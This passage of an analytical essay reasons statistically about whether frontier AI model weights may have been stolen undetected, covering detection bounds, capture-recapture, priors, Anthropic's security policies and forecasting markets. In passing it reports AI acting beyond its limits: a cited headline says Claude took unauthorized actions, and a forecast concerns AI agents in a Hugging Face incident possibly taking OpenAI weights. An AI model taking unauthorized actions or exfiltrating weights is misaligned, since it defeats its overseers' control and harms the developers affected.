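That calculation allows only one year for each theft to come to light, but some take longer. The group that stole Microsoft's signing key may have had it for two years before a customer noticed. Seeing no thefts in 2026 is therefore better evidence that none happened in 2023 than that none happened in 2026.

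### What a count of zero rules out

An outsider might instead ask how many thefts could be happening across the whole industry without anyone seeing one. If thefts occur independently, at an average of $\lambda$ a year, outsiders will notice an average of $\lambda d$. The chance that they notice none is $e^{-\lambda d}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

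With the same illustrative sensitivities, the bound is about 3 public leaks and 60 covert thefts a year. Even if covert thefts averaged 60 a year, one year in 20 would pass without a sighting.

The bound of 60 thefts is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many took place. The lack of sightings doesn't make so high a number doubtful, but other facts do, including how few developers have weights worth stealing.

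The bound for public leaks is as high as 3 a year, even though outsiders would notice nearly all of them, because it concerns the long-run average and a single year can be quiet by luck. Ten quiet years would lower it to about 0.3 leaks a year, but the bound for covert thefts would still be 6.

Nobody has measured $d$ for covert thefts. That would require counting how many of a set of known thefts outsiders had noticed independently, and no such set exists. Mock thefts can't replace it, because they measure what the developer's own staff would notice. If $d$ were 1 percent, the bound would be 300.

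### Combining several ways of noticing

Outsiders don't rely on a single source of evidence. Suppose researchers testing suspicious models would catch 5 percent of covert thefts, an intelligence service's informants 10 percent, and security companies examining hackers' servers another 10 percent. If these chances are independent, the combined sensitivity is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.23$$

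A year with no sign of theft would then lower the estimated chance of theft from 10 percent to 7.9 percent. Catching 90 percent of thefts would take 22 independent methods that each caught 10 percent.

The methods may all depend on the same slip by the thief, such as telling too many people about the stolen model. Suppose one thief in five makes that slip, and the three methods catch 25, 50 and 50 percent of those who do. Individually, the methods still catch 5, 10 and 10 percent of all thefts, but together they catch only 16 percent. Adding more methods of this kind could never raise the total above 20 percent, because the other 80 percent of thieves never make the slip.

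The SolarWinds hack shows how badly an assumption of independence can fail. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo describes how a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in routine software updates. About 18,000 organizations installed it, and the group then planted malware in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and the security company FireEye.

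If each of 200 victims had an independent 5 percent chance of noticing the intrusion, the chance of all of them missing it would be less than 1 in 28,000. Yet by Nevo's account the group had about 14 months of undetected access. The malware reached every victim through the same trusted channel and stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its controllers, so precautions that hid it from one victim were likely to hide it from the others.

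### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

Biologists often count animals they can't see by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If the two batches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish, and $m$ fish are in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m}$$

The same method works on lists of events. Suppose a government agency knows of 12 intrusions at AI companies, a security company knows of 10, and four are on both lists. The agency found four of the security company's 10 cases, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all intrusions, its 12 cases imply a total of 30. The two lists contain 18 different intrusions, so another 12 would be on neither.

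This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an intrusion more likely to be on the other, but security companies and governments share information. If sharing raised the overlap from four cases to eight, the estimate would fall to 15, even though the true number hadn't changed.

A bigger problem is that the method can only count intrusions that had some chance of being on each list. Suppose 50 more intrusions left no evidence that either organization could find. The lists and their overlap would not change, so the estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 80.

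For confirmed covert thefts of weights, both lists are empty, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A common correction for small samples avoids this but gives an estimate of zero, however many thefts there have been. Adding public leaks to the lists doesn't help. If two researchers each listed LLaMA and miqu, the method would estimate a total of two, which might be right for public leaks but would give no information about covert thefts.

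### Where the starting probability should come from

Seeing no evidence of a covert theft only slightly lowers the probability that one happened, so an outsider's conclusion depends mostly on the starting probability. One way to choose it is to estimate how many serious attempts thieves will make in a year and how likely each is to succeed.

Two independent attempts with a 5 percent chance of success each give about a 10 percent chance of at least one theft, the figure used above. Three independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each give 49 percent. Someone who thinks states have little reason to steal a model that a free one will soon match might expect one attempt every five years with a 10 percent chance of success, or about a 2 percent chance of theft per year. None of these assumptions is absurd.

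| Starting probability | After a quiet year, 5% sensitivity | After a quiet year, 23% sensitivity | After a quiet year, 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 49% | 43% | 1% |

Thefts from other well-defended targets suggest a high prior probability of theft. Nevo points out that most US national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, but China stole many of the designs and built a similar aircraft.

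These cases show that capable states can steal closely guarded secrets, but not how often they succeed. People remember famous thefts and rarely hear of failed attempts. Breaching some part of a large agency is also much easier than copying one particular file. Even the SolarWinds intruders used their backdoor against only about one in 90 of the organizations that had installed it, though a leading AI developer would be a more attractive target than most.

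### What Anthropic's policies promise

A developer's safety framework can show which attackers the developer is trying to stop. Under its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would check whether models that needed its "ASL-3" protections were "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Anthropic's list of the attackers covered, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, includes state programs only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The blog post argues that Anthropic probably fails to meet even this standard, which the post interprets as covering corporate espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

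Even if Anthropic fully complied with the ASL-3 standard, that would not justify a low starting probability of theft by a state that had specifically targeted the company.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy had centered on "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards, including against theft, once a model passed a certain level of ability. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with rules for redactions and outside review.

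These reports may give outsiders more information than a pass or fail. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about AI hacking was the biggest reason for the changes in that month's report, including those to its appendix on weight security. Hacking isn't one of the four threats the policy formally rates.

### Estimates of current security

Companies don't publish their positions on RAND's scale, but two specialists offered estimates in spring 2025. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights and Google possibly at level 3.

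Dean's reasoning rested mainly on insiders. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with the weights in their daily research. For research secrets, Dean also assumed that about 0.5 percent of employees with privileged access were leaking to the other side, a rate based on spies in the Manhattan Project. At that rate, 1,000 such employees would include five leakers, but this doesn't establish whether any of them could get a terabyte file out of the building.

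The two estimates broadly agree, but they may not be independent, because Thiergart mentioned *AI 2027* in the talk. Both are more than 18 months old. Developers have since put more people on security, but AI has made attackers more capable, so it isn't clear whether the weights are now safer.

By Dean's definition, a developer at a given level has a 95 percent chance of resisting one attempt of up to two months by the matching class of attacker. A developer at level 4 that faced two standard state operations in a year would therefore have up to about a 10 percent chance of losing its weights. The chance would presumably be higher at level 2, but the definition doesn't determine by how much.

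### Forecasts of theft

In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American developer's best model in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month. The scenario is a single storyline, so it doesn't provide a probability. It also assumes that a government would notice much more than the 5 percent of thefts in the example above. That is possible if its intelligence services are watching the thief.

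Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and described a "strong consensus" that one would. People who attend these workshops may worry about theft more than other experts do. If, for illustration, the consensus meant an 80 percent chance, the risk would be about 29 percent a year for the whole American industry, or about 7 percent a year for each of five developers if spread evenly. A high probability of theft for the industry can therefore be compatible with a fairly low starting probability for one company.

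A narrower forecast comes from a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken a proprietary model's weights. The price in about May 2026 implied a 41 percent chance. Two automated traders gave lower estimates, of 18 and 25 percent. One gave as its reasons that a theft would have to succeed, include weights and be announced by the company, and that no major developer had reported such a theft in the market's first two and a half years.

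For this question, the trader is right to treat the lack of announcements as evidence, because announcements are public and outsiders would notice practically all of them. Laplace's rule, a simple method for estimating the chance of events that have never happened, gives a similar answer. After 30 months without an announcement, the chance of one in the next seven months is 7/(30 + 7), or 19 percent.

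But theft can be likely even when an announcement is unlikely. An 18 percent chance of at least one announcement means an average of about 0.2 announced thefts. If developers found and announced a quarter of all thefts, the average number of thefts in those seven months would be 0.8. If they announced only 5 percent, it would be four. Anyone who thinks four is too many must believe either that developers would announce more than 5 percent of thefts or that even the sceptical trader's 18 percent was too high.

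On Metaculus, another forecasting site, 14 people gave a 7 percent chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the AI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had taken OpenAI weights. In a separate Manifold market, the chance that a Russian actor would be publicly blamed for stealing a frontier developer's weights before 2030 stood at 50 percent, but with only three traders, that figure is very weak evidence.

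| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's poll | A state steals a frontier American model before 2030 | "Strong consensus" that it will |
| Manifold | One of four developers announces a theft before 2027 | 41% |
| Two automated traders on that market | The same | 18% and 25% |
| Metaculus | Someone confirms that the Hugging Face intruder took OpenAI weights, before 2027 | 7% |
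| Manifold, three traders | Someone publicly blames a Russian actor before 2030 | 50% |

Dean's poll is the only one about theft itself. The others cover only thefts that someone announces, confirms or attributes, so an outsider can't use their figures as a starting probability of theft without first estimating what share of thefts become public.

### Anthropic's training delay

Developers' actions can also be evidence. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

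On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated aim, quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, was to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is also replacing outside suppliers' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal.

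Anthropic's announcement that it was delaying the training of its latest AI model is poor evidence that anyone has taken its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive, said no specific security incident or concern lay behind the decision. A theft that Anthropic had failed to notice couldn't have prompted the delay either. The announcement is better evidence about the company's defenses, because it shows that Amodei wanted them to be stronger before the next model existed.

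### Two ways to misread silence

An outsider who hears of no thefts for a year can't conclude that the weights are safe, because covert thefts would probably go unreported. Suppose the quiet year lowers the probability that someone has secretly stolen the weights from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. A regulator is considering a $5 million precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss if the weights had already been stolen. The expected benefit is $10 million before the quiet year and $9.5 million afterwards, so the regulator should pay for the precaution in both cases.

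As long as outsiders are more likely to report a theft when one has happened than when none has, a lack of reports can only lower the overall chance of theft. It is not a sign of theft, even if a skilled spy would leave no evidence, because outsiders would also see nothing if nobody had stolen anything.

Seeing no sign of a theft can change which kind of theft is more likely. Suppose a 10 percent chance of theft consists of a 5 percent chance of a careless theft, which outsiders would notice half the time, and a 5 percent chance of a careful one, which they would notice 2 percent of the time. After a year in which outsiders notice nothing, the chance that a careless theft occurred falls to 2.6 percent, while the chance of a careful one stays at about 5 percent. The total falls to 7.6 percent, but if there was a theft, the odds are now about two to one that the thief was careful.

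Silence becomes suspicious when a developer stops making a statement that outsiders expect. Suppose a company reports every three months that it has reviewed its logs and found no evidence of theft, then leaves that statement out of one report. Before the omission, an outsider might have thought there was a 1 percent chance that the company had found a theft. If they also thought the company would omit the statement 60 percent of the time when it had found a theft and 5 percent of the time when it hadn't, the omission would raise that chance to about 11 percent. That would justify asking the company why the statement is missing, but not accusing it of hiding a theft.
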